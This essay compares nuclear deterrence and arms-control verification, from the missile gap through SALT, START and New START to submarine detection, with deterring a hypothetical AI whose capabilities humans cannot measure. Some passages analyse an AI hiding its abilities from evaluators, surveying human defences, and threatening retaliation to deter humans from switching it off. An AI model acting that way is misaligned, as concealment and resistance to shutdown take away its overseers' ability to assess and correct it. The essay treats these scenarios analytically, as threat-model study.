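# Observable nuclear forces and hidden AI capabilities: what deterrence needs each side to know

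## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains by acting. Between nuclear powers it has depended partly on what each side could find out about the other's weapons, and some of those weapons are easy to see. Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (2026) counted the silos on commercial satellite images: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced roughly three kilometres apart. They could do this without help from the Chinese government, which had barely acknowledged the fields.

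An AI model's skills can't be photographed the way a missile silo can. They are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An outside observer can learn something from the size of the file and from the data centre's building and power supply. But nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the model could, for example, take over a hospital's computers. Developers find out mainly by giving the model tasks and watching what it does.

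The Modern War Institute at West Point, in a piece on the limits of the nuclear analogy for AI, described how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that collected radioactive samples in the days and weeks after the explosion, but some senior US officials did not believe there had been a test until they saw further intelligence. The institute expects no comparable way to detect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field. It is mostly concerned with rival states trying to judge how advanced each other's AI is. The problem is harder if the opponent is the AI system itself, because a system with hidden capabilities may be able to study the people trying to assess it.

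### What deterrence requires

A threat can deter only if the side making it is able and willing to do serious harm, and the opponent knows this. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Deterrence* (2020) lists much the same requirements as "capability, credibility, and communication".

Awareness is the easiest of these to overlook because it lies in the opponent's mind. The US defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967), in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, insisted that the American ability to retaliate had to be real and that a potential aggressor had to believe in both that ability and the American will to use it. A Cold War text reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), a US think tank, goes further and defines deterrence as "the set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders" about American capabilities and will. If that is right, a mistaken belief can make deterrence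 succeed or fail. Henry Kissinger concluded, in a passage that appears in Arms Control Wonk's *The Psychology of Deterrence* (2014), that a bluff the opponent takes seriously deters better than a genuine threat the opponent takes for a bluff. A weapon the opponent has never heard of cannot deter an attack, though it may help to win a war.

The ability to do harm also depends on whether the weapons would survive an attack long enough to be used. This point is central to Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959). Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, responded to a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He argued that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of the bomb crater itself, the chance of one of them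 surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

On this view, deterrence comes from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that such a force must clear, and failure at any one can prevent effective retaliation. The force must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, and it must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel, penetrate the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

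McNamara's figures from eight years later describe a force that had cleared them. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. A Soviet first strike would have had to eliminate more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to bring the retaliation below that level, assuming the surviving weapons reached their targets. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability on this scale, either one brings about its own destruction by attacking. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

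Deterrence in this scheme requires two kinds of knowledge. The side being deterred must know enough about the threat to take it seriously. The side making the threat must know enough about its opponent's attacking power to judge whether its own weapons would survive. McNamara dealt with gaps in the second kind of knowledge by assuming the worst plausible case and building enough to cope with it.

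### Which AI system is meant

Most of the ways AI might cause harm have nothing to do with deterrence. A faulty medical program, for example, has no plans for anyone to discourage. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Simon Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The systems he has in mind have goals that conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

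The conflict of goals could arise without anyone intending it. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing goals into it directly. The system may therefore learn something other than what they meant, or something that matches their wishes in training but not elsewhere. Goldstein adds that more power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with different aims could all compete with humans for them.

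A threat is worth issuing only to a system that can reason strategically, which means anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. A system that cannot do this has no expected losses for a threat to change. The powerful systems Goldstein has in mind could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism. The adversary could be a single machine, or it could be a swarm of identical agents or an organisation of different ones that act together well enough to compete with human states.

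The comparison with nuclear rivals applies only when an AI system's power falls within a wide middle range, where it could resist human efforts to control it and humans could still inflict losses on it for trying. A system much weaker than humans may want things they oppose, but they can stop it. If the system is much stronger, it would lose almost nothing by fighting them. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on ant-hills, where we don't need a theory of deterrence to explain why the ants don't discourage them.

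This adversary is hypothetical, not a description of the products that AI companies sell today. The definition is awkward because it fixes the system's power in advance, and humans are supposed to have trouble measuring that power. People could be dealing with a system inside the band and believe that it was still well below it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that deterrence would work worse between humans and such a system than between nuclear rivals runs as follows.

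1. Nuclear deterrence was steadier because each side could observe the other's forces.
2. Humans cannot measure an AI system's true capabilities, that is, what it could do if it tried with good tools and instructions.
3. The AI system can inventory human defences.
4. Knowledge this one-sided makes deterrence less reliable.

Each of these can be false while the other three are true.

McNamara told his audience in San Francisco that the United States had 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, and that most of these were hidden beneath the sea at all times. He wanted Moscow to know how many there were but not where they were. An argument that credits openness alone is therefore wrong about the history, because concealment also helped keep deterrence stable. The two sides were not equally open, either. Wohlstetter complained in 1959 that a totalitarian country could keep its forces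 secret much better than a Western democracy could, so one-sided knowledge was already a worry in the nuclear case.

Goldstein gives several reasons for the premise about measurement. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Training produces methods that no programmer wrote, and a system may act quite differently in settings unlike those it was tested in. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from. These are good reasons to doubt any precise figure, but weaker reasons to doubt a rough upper bound, which may be all a cautious planner needs.

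Goldstein also raises the objection that both sides might find the outcome of such a conflict hard to predict, and in the same way. An AI system that has never attacked a power grid may not know whether it could, in which case it has no private knowledge of that ability to hide. Goldstein still expects the two sides to disagree about the outcome, partly because they may analyse the same evidence differently and partly because humans may be overconfident.

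The AI's inventory of human defences may leave out whatever defenders have kept off the network or never written down. Even a correct entry for an alarm system doesn't show whether anyone responds to the alarm. These limits weaken the assumption that the AI can inventory human defences, which seems the safest of the four because people publish so much.

The conclusion depends most on the last premise, and nuclear strategists have long disagreed about something close to it. Uncertainty can make an attacker hesitate. The Modern War Institute acknowledges this in discussing AI that fills the battlefield with decoys and false signals. Doubt about the nuclear balance, it says, may encourage arms racing but may also weaken the temptation to strike first. Wohlstetter criticized commentators who took comfort from uncertainty as such. An aggressor can watch the defender's forces and choose to strike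 when they are weakest, so much of the uncertainty is the defender's alone. "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his," he wrote. His warning fits humans' position rather well if they cannot measure the AI and the AI can survey them.

One-sided knowledge need not damage every threat equally. Suppose humans want to deter the AI from attacking, and they have a way of shutting down its data centres that would survive the attack. An AI that has surveyed human defences will know about it, which satisfies the awareness requirement. The AI's knowledge helps the humans here if the defence is sound, but if the defence has a hole, the AI will learn about that too. Humans who don't know what the AI can do, however, cannot tell whether their shutdown system would survive. McNamara faced the same difficulty and responded by planning for the worst case. Now suppose the AI wants to deter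 humans from switching it off, and really could retaliate. Humans who cannot see that ability may go ahead, and both sides then suffer from a conflict that a visible threat would have prevented. Goldstein analyses failures of this kind with a bargaining model, in which war becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win.

### Five things one side may know about the other

"Observable" and "hidden" are too coarse for this argument, since the size of a submarine force can be public while its location is secret. It helps to distinguish five things each side might know.

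| Object | Question about a missile force | Question about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the opponent have such a weapon? | Is there a system of this kind, and does it have the skill at all? |
| Number | How many launchers, missiles and warheads? | How many copies are running, and on how much computing hardware? |
| Location | Where are they? | Which machines hold the weights and run the copies? |
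| Performance | Would they work, and how well? | How much could the system achieve if it tried? |
| Intention | When would the opponent use them? | What is the system aiming at, and when would it act on that aim? |

China's silo fields are large concrete structures in open desert. Their existence and location have been plain for years, but outsiders had to guess what the silos held. In September 2026, the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list reported in *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026) that Beijing, after five years of silence, had decided to disclose some of this information itself.

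Missiles are harder to count than silos, because a silo can be empty. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports a Pentagon estimate that about 100 of the new silos hold missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though they accept that it may have happened unseen. Warheads are harder still to count, because China is thought to keep nearly all of them apart from their launchers. Korda, who discovered one of the silo fields and can see the sites in great detail, had been unable to confirm any warheads there, according to the Florida public radio station WLRN (2026). His group can account for its estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads only by assigning many of them to silos that may still be empty.

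Evidence of how well the silos worked emerged by accident. In early 2024, press reports described a US intelligence finding that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. Satellite images from that April and May showed covers on more than 30 silos at Yumen, which Kristensen and colleagues interpreted as a sign of repair work. The covers would have been hard to interpret without the intelligence finding, and before they went up, the faulty silos looked like any others.

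The images don't show China's intentions. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, notes that many in Washington see a sprint towards parity with the United States, while Chinese sources suggest that Beijing is following an old policy of sizing its force according to who its leaders think the main adversary is. Both readings are consistent with the 320 silos. In its November 2025 white paper, Beijing promised to keep nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires but, as Liang points out, did not explicitly explain why that minimum had grown.

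The first two premises concern different items on this list. Satellites mostly revealed the existence, number and location of nuclear forces. People say they cannot measure an AI system's performance, but satellites never directly showed how well nuclear forces would perform either. The comparison is fair only if it covers the same things on both sides, including how well each rival knew the other's missiles would work and how well humans could count the machines on which an AI runs.

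Uncertainty about an adversary's intentions matters more when its capabilities are also uncertain. McNamara admitted that he could not say with absolute certainty whether the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. He called the question in a sense irrelevant, because American forces would be able to retaliate whatever Moscow intended. He could set intention aside because he was confident about what Soviet weapons could and could not do to those forces. People who did not know the limits of an AI system's performance would lack that confidence, so the system's goals would matter much more to them.

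## How nuclear forces came to be counted

In August 1960 the American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would build, although they could not positively identify a single operational launch site there. ICBMs could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The State Department's Office of the Historian has since published the forecast, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The agencies conceded that they lacked the direct evidence to establish the size or pace of the Soviet programme. They tried to work out how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to attack American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They sketched three possible programmes and disagreed about which was nearest the truth.

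The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the numbers each agency had projected. The table compares them with the figures that replaced them in September 1961.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
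| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In 1960, an election year, critics charged that the Soviet Union was about to take a commanding lead in missiles. People called this supposed lead the missile gap.

The Army's intelligence chief had objected to the 1960 forecast in a footnote. He noted that much of the direct evidence was negative, and thought that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. He was right about the overestimates, but his colleagues had some reason to distrust negative evidence. According to a July 1960 study in a volume of declassified documents from the CIA (1995), photography had covered only 13.6 percent of the Soviet land suitable for missile bases in the previous eighteen months. The analysts also estimated that rail passengers could observe a fifth of what was theoretically in view, after allowing for fog, trees, darkness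 and interference from security men.

### What the satellites found

American U-2 spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot one down and captured its pilot. Their replacement, the Corona satellite, photographed the ground on film and ejected the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air as it came down by parachute. According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the first thirteen missions returned no usable pictures. The fourteenth, launched on 18 August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were coarse, with an average resolution of 20 to 30 feet, but interpreters found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in them.

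The declassified papers suggest that the CIA's interpreters took more than a year to dispel the missile gap, rather than the few months given in the agency's short history. In May 1961 the agency still favoured an estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers in its briefing notes. Early that September its acting director, Cabell (1961), told the White House in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that this was probably too high, and that views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. The new joint estimate of 21 September, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of Soviet launchers that could fire missiles at the United States at 10 to 25.

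The analysts had new evidence from electronic data on Soviet test flights, reports from clandestine sources, and the photographs. Interpreters knew what the launch pads looked like at Tyuratam, the Soviet test range, so they could look for the same layout elsewhere. They searched near railways because they believed that the missile system depended heavily on rail transport. They positively identified three complexes under construction and a possible fourth. At Yur'ya, where building was furthest along, they could make out eight launchers in pairs.

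The range of 10 to 25 launchers was partly inferred. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and one operational complex. The high figure allowed for complexes that the satellites had missed, because they had good coverage of only about half of the country's railway mileage. The Air Force had the same photographs and still believed that there were about 50 launchers. In 1960 the agencies' projections for the following year had differed by as many as 150 launchers. Now they disagreed by about 40, though the disagreement was no smaller as a ratio. The Air Force still thought that Soviet ICBMs seriously threatened American nuclear forces, while the other agencies considered the threat limited. The first real count therefore removed the most alarming answers but did not settle how serious the threat was, which was the question that mattered most for deterrence.

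Secrecy had let Moscow exaggerate its missile force. Cabell noted that Soviet propaganda, helped by the country's successes in space, had cultivated an image of great ICBM strength, while Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a small force of a cumbersome first model. People who worry about an AI system hiding its abilities are concerned with the opposite case, in which the system is more capable than it appears.

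The episode also casts some doubt on the claim that observation made nuclear deterrence steady. For several years American leaders had to deter an opponent whose missiles they could not count to within a factor of ten, and no nuclear war followed. That is only one case, and bombers made up much of the threat on both sides. Kenneth Greer, who wrote Corona's classified history for the CIA in 1973, thought that without the satellites the United States would have spent much more on defence and might have been pushed into a world war. As an in-house historian, he had reason to praise the programme. The Air Force's earlier forecasts make his claim about spending easier to believe than his claim about war.

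Once satellites had photographed the same areas repeatedly, the absence of missile sites in the pictures became useful evidence. In 1968 an intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes during the past year. According to Greer, analysts were confident that Corona would have shown any that existed. Missile complexes were slow to build, so a satellite could pass over one many times before it was finished. The 1961 estimate allowed about two years for even the simpler type, or perhaps eighteen months once the builders had gained experience.

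### Agreeing not to hide

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. Each side would check on the other by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors, rather than by sending inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change existing construction practices, so a plant that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

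The wording was vague partly because the satellites were secret. The U.S. government did not acknowledge until 1978 that it used them for intelligence. Within the government, people were franker about how much the satellites had contributed to the agreements. Richard Helms, then CIA director, said President Nixon had been able to sign because of confidence that intelligence could monitor compliance.

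Negotiators limited launchers, bombers and submarines because satellites could see them. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) describes the compromise behind this choice. Each side wanted enough information to catch serious cheating, but neither would reveal so much that it felt less secure. Counting the warheads inside a missile would have meant letting the rival's officials get very close to it. The negotiators instead agreed on counting rules, which assigned each visible vehicle a number of weapons, usually based on the most it could carry.

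SALT II, signed in June 1979, shows how such rules worked. By then many missiles carried several re-entry vehicles, the casings that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and could aim them at separate targets. Satellites could not show how many a missile in a closed silo carried. The treaty, reproduced in full in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, therefore counted missiles by type. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having them. If a launcher had been developed and tested for such a missile, all launchers of its type counted as launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet RS-18 had been flight-tested both with a single warhead and with several, so even an RS-18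 carrying one warhead counted towards the limit on multiple-warhead missiles.

This moved the problem from the silo to the test range, where missiles flew in the open and broadcast data about their performance. These broadcasts, called telemetry, were among the few ways to learn how well the other side's weapons worked. The country testing a missile also had a strong reason to make it perform well, because it needed to know whether the weapon was reliable. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification, which left much room for dispute over what counted as impeding it.

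Even a count based on tests could be too high. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven re-entry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Across its 550 launchers for the missile, counting seven instead of three would have raised the total from 1,650 warheads to 3,850. The treaty resolved the discrepancy through a written American undertaking not to test or deploy the missile with more than three re-entry vehicles while the treaty lasted.

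Other provisions kept the visible objects easy to tell apart:

- Neither side could put shelters over its ICBM silos if they impeded verification. China, which was not a party, was free to put up the covers that appeared at Yumen in 2024.
- New or converted launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had to look different from launchers for other missiles.
- The Soviet Union had to alter 31 tanker aircraft, built to a bomber design, so that their visible features showed that they could not do a bomber's job.

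The Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire did not fit this scheme. The two sides disputed whether it could reach the United States, which depended on its range and on whether it refuelled in flight. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised President Carter in writing that his country would not give the aircraft that ability, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Satellites can help to check a production rate by watching factories and airfields. The promise about range was harder to check, and Carter accepted it as a condition of the agreement.

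The two governments also agreed on a set of numbers, including 1,398 ICBM launchers for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States as of November 1978. Each side could now compare the figure its rival had supplied with its own photographs. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986 (Morić and Korda, 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*).

### From launchers to warheads

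The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, required much more cooperation. A fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists lists twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition, along with permanent monitoring at the plants that assembled mobile ICBMs. The two sides exchanged data on their weapons and bases, and notified each other of changes. They also had to hand over telemetry tapes from missile tests, with the information needed to interpret them. With limited exceptions, they could no longer encrypt the signals.

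The treaty still calculated warhead totals instead of counting the warheads on each missile. Under the text in NTI's *START I Treaty*, each deployed missile launcher counted as containing one missile, and each existing type of missile had an agreed number of warheads, listed in an accompanying memorandum. A country with 100 launchers for a missile with an agreed number of ten therefore had 1,000 warheads for treaty purposes, even if half the missiles carried only three. Similarly, under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* text, each of the sealed canisters that held some missiles counted as containing a missile from the time it left the plant that loaded it until the missile was launched or removed for elimination.

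According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START I generally counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had carried in tests, and telemetry helped to establish that number. Inspectors who examined a missile checked only that it carried no more than that.

The resulting totals could be far too high. In the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 deployed warheads. The Pentagon's figure, under the looser rules of a 2002 treaty, was below 2,200 (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019). Both governments knew how the larger number was calculated. A cautious rival could use it as an upper limit, but it was a poor estimate of how many warheads American missiles actually carried.

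New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, replaced the ceiling with a count wherever that was practical. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the three limits for each country:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, as the treaty counted them
- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

The last limit was meant to prevent breakout, a rapid move beyond the agreed levels, by stopping either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers and idle bombers.

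Each country now declared how many re-entry vehicles each of its missiles carried. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, chose a missile and counted. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, but inspectors still had to be able to tell how many there were. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier that inspectors could compare with the declared lists. The identifiers made it harder to pass one weapon off as another or to keep a secret stock, especially of truck-mounted missiles. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled ICBM or submarine-launched missile left the plant at Votkinsk, so that the Americans would know when to watch.

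Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Inspectors saw only a small part of the other side's force in any year. But because they chose which missile to inspect, a country that cheated on many missiles ran a real risk of being caught.

The rule for bombers was cruder. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so an inspector looking inside one would find nothing to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. A country with 1,500 warheads on its missiles and 50 nuclear bombers would therefore have an official total of 1,550, exactly at the limit. If it had enough weapons in storage to load each bomber with 16 to 20, it could have 2,300 to 2,500 altogether without breaking the rule, because its official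 total would still be 1,550.

START I therefore overstated the number of warheads on many missiles, while New START left out most of the weapons that bombers could carry. Neither error misled the other side's planners, because they knew the counting rules and could work back from an official total to a range of possible arsenals. This required a good idea of what each vehicle could carry, which both countries had after decades of watching tests and inspecting equipment.

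Anderson and McDonald note that no US-Russian treaty has ever required a count of total warhead stockpiles, including weapons in storage and shorter-range weapons. In 1997 the two governments agreed in principle to try, but nothing came of it. Anderson and McDonald think the lack of a full count matters less for deterrence than one might expect. They argue that a bomber deters because it can reach a distant target, and the enemy can only assume what it is carrying.

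That seems right for the threat of retaliation, where a rough idea of the damage is enough. It holds less well for a defender who wants to know whether its silos would survive a first strike. That depends on how many warheads the attacker can aim at them, which the two sides can't work out from a count of missiles unless they also know how many warheads each missile carries.

### How good verification had to be

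With so many approximations, no treaty could guarantee detection of every violation. Paul Nitze, who helped negotiate SALT I and later led American talks on intermediate-range missiles, proposed a test that became the usual American standard. Under this test, verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The U.S. State Department (2010) used the language of this standard when it announced that New START "can be effectively verified".

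Nitze's standard depends on the size of a violation and on timing. A few extra warheads might break a treaty without changing what either side could do in a war. A larger violation is tolerable only if detecting and responding to it takes less time than the cheat needs to gain an advantage. Suppose a country secretly starts a missile complex that will take two years to build, and its rival notices after six months. The rival then has eighteen months to protest, build more weapons or move its own forces. The standard works better for silos, which take a long time to dig, than for warheads. A country can add warheads to missiles it already has without any digging, and a satellite may see little.

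Both judgements also assume that someone can estimate a violation's military effect. Analysts could do this for missiles because they knew roughly what one more launcher would add. For an AI system, they might be able to see how much computing hardware there was but still be unsure how it affected what the system could do. Nitze's question about what counts as significant would then be hard to answer, even with an accurate hardware count.

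### The state of verification in 2026

The New START arrangements began to break down well before the treaty ended. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and linked any return to the United States ending its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. For 2024, however, the department judged that Russia had probably stayed just under the warhead limit for long periods and may at times have slightly exceeded it.

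American analysts reached that judgement with remote sensing alone. Assessing so small a difference in warheads without inspecting a missile is impressive, but they had to qualify the judgement with "may" and "probably". Under the treaty's inspection system, a team could have gone to a base and counted the re-entry vehicles on a missile of its choice. By Nitze's standard the possible excess hardly mattered, because a few warheads beyond 1,550 would not have given Russia a usable advantage. Strict compliance would have been harder to judge, because the evidence could neither establish a violation nor rule one out.

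In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not accept the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its limits ended, as did the two countries' commitments under it not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The satellites still fly, and some older arrangements survived the suspension. Morić and Korda reported in November 2025 that the two countries were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

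Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda propose using "cooperative technical means" to rebuild verification without on-site inspections, which they think are not politically feasible for now. The two countries would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data, and deliberately show their weapons to each other's satellites. Each would open silo doors as the other's satellite passed overhead, to show whether there was a missile inside, and paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers to make them easier to identify. To count warheads, they could extend the bomber rule by assigning a fixed number to every kind of delivery vehicle, or they could expose the re-entry vehicles on a missile during an agreed satellite pass.

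Morić and Korda acknowledge that a camera cannot tell a nuclear re-entry vehicle from a decoy, so the display would give only an upper limit on the warheads shown. It would also show one missile at one moment, and the crew could change its load afterwards. Morić and Korda expect the scheme to make cheating harder without removing all doubt, and to be easier to negotiate than inspections. Opening the silo doors is probably the most useful part, because outside observers have argued for years over how many of China's new silos hold missiles. If Beijing were willing, this would help to answer that question.

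So far no government has adopted the plan. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called this useful but far from enough. He noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had held formal nuclear talks since 2010 with no tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. As of his December article, the United States had not begun arms control negotiations with Russia or China.

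## What nuclear deterrence left hidden

When a missile submarine is in port, a satellite can photograph it, and analysts who know its class can say how many missiles it carries. Once it dives, its crew tries to keep it hidden until it returns. A rival that can count the submarines knows roughly how much retaliation to expect. If it can also track them at sea, it can sink them first and may then face no retaliation.

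The first premise is that nuclear deterrence was more stable because each side could observe the other's forces. This is plausible for the number of submarines but wrong for their location.

### Counting weapons without finding them

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours (2026) why submarines are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so searchers mostly have to listen. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines make very little noise. An attacker would also need to find every submarine at once, because any one it missed might carry as many as 200 warheads.

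Mobile land missiles work in a similar way. Russia and China carry some of theirs on large trucks, which can hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. Under START I, American inspectors at a Russian missile plant could count new missiles as they left, without learning where the trucks would be on a given night. *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes a similar arrangement for certain missiles on ships and submarines. Washington and Moscow would exchange confidential totals twice a year without revealing what any particular vessel was carrying.

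Silos are different because everyone knows where they are. For protection, they depend on thick concrete and on being too numerous for an attacker to destroy.

Soviet submarines were sometimes less well hidden than Moscow needed them to be. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy tracked them. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones, relying on how sound travels in the deep ocean. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again further down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so they stay near it and can carry for hundreds of miles.

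The microphones gave a rough position, and aircraft and quiet American submarines then closed in. Some of the submarines followed a Soviet boat for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times. Many strategists of the period still wrote as if missile submarines were invulnerable. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any given time, since the Soviet Union also had hundreds of silos.

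### Better aim and better sensors

The American political scientists Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018) that hiding and hardening weapons are both becoming less effective. They think technology increasingly favours counterforce, meaning attacks to destroy an opponent's weapons before it can use them.

Their clearest evidence concerns silos. In 1985 the most powerful warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo. A silo targeted by two of these warheads therefore had about a 21 percent chance of surviving (0.46 × 0.46), so an attack with two warheads on each of 200 silos would have left about 42. By 2018 the chance of destroying a silo had risen to roughly 75 percent for a land-based warhead. For the best submarine-launched warhead, it had risen from under 10 percent to about 80 percent. *Nuclear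 Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center policy brief by the same two authors, puts that last figure at about 90 percent.

Lieber and Press conclude that a comparable strike could now destroy all 200 silos. Two warheads per silo, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying it, would still leave about eight silos intact, so the rest of the improvement probably comes from rapid retargeting, which lets crews reassign a failed missile's targets to a reserve missile.

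Accuracy also eases an old problem with sending several warheads at one target. Warheads that arrive within three to five seconds of each other can destroy one another, and six to eight seconds after the first explosion, a dust cloud forms that can destroy later arrivals. Planners could therefore send only about two warheads at each target. If the first missed, its dust would shield the silo from later warheads. Accurate warheads seldom miss, and a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust over the target to block later warheads.

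Counting the trucks that carry mobile missiles takes only an occasional clear photograph, but following them requires almost continuous watching. Lieber and Press calculated that existing American radar satellites could photograph the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least every 90 minutes. A truck can travel far in that time, but they think drones could watch the whole road network continuously. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise describes a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

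Carr and MacDonald, two researchers at MIT, soon replied. They accepted the figures for silos but pointed out that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. That was a fair point in 2018, but it is weaker now that China has built three silo fields. They also objected that Lieber and Press had listed only the trends that help the searcher. Hiders can jam sensors and attack satellites, so better sensors alone do not determine who will win. Lieber and Press answered that rich countries could keep up while poorer ones would struggle. This narrows their claim considerably, because it means the United States, at least, can protect its retaliatory force.

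Submarines are the biggest obstacle to their argument. The physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that nothing in the article threatened missiles deep in the ocean, and Lieber and Press replied that at times in the Cold War the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. More recent work mostly favours the submarines:

- Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed the technologies that people expect to expose submarines. He found that only one, AI that helps to interpret underwater sound, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.
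- Stefanick (2025) judges that a campaign against American missile submarines would require enormous spending for a very uncertain result.
- *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

Some analysts disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that submarines may eventually be unable to avoid detection. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make disarming strikes feasible by the mid-2030s. Sanchez's forecast covers technologies that people already discuss, and a rapid series of AI-driven discoveries is the development most likely to prove it wrong.

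*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports the optimists' view that even a vulnerable nuclear force has a large deterrent effect. An attacker who is 95 percent sure of destroying every weapon still faces a 5 percent chance of losing cities.

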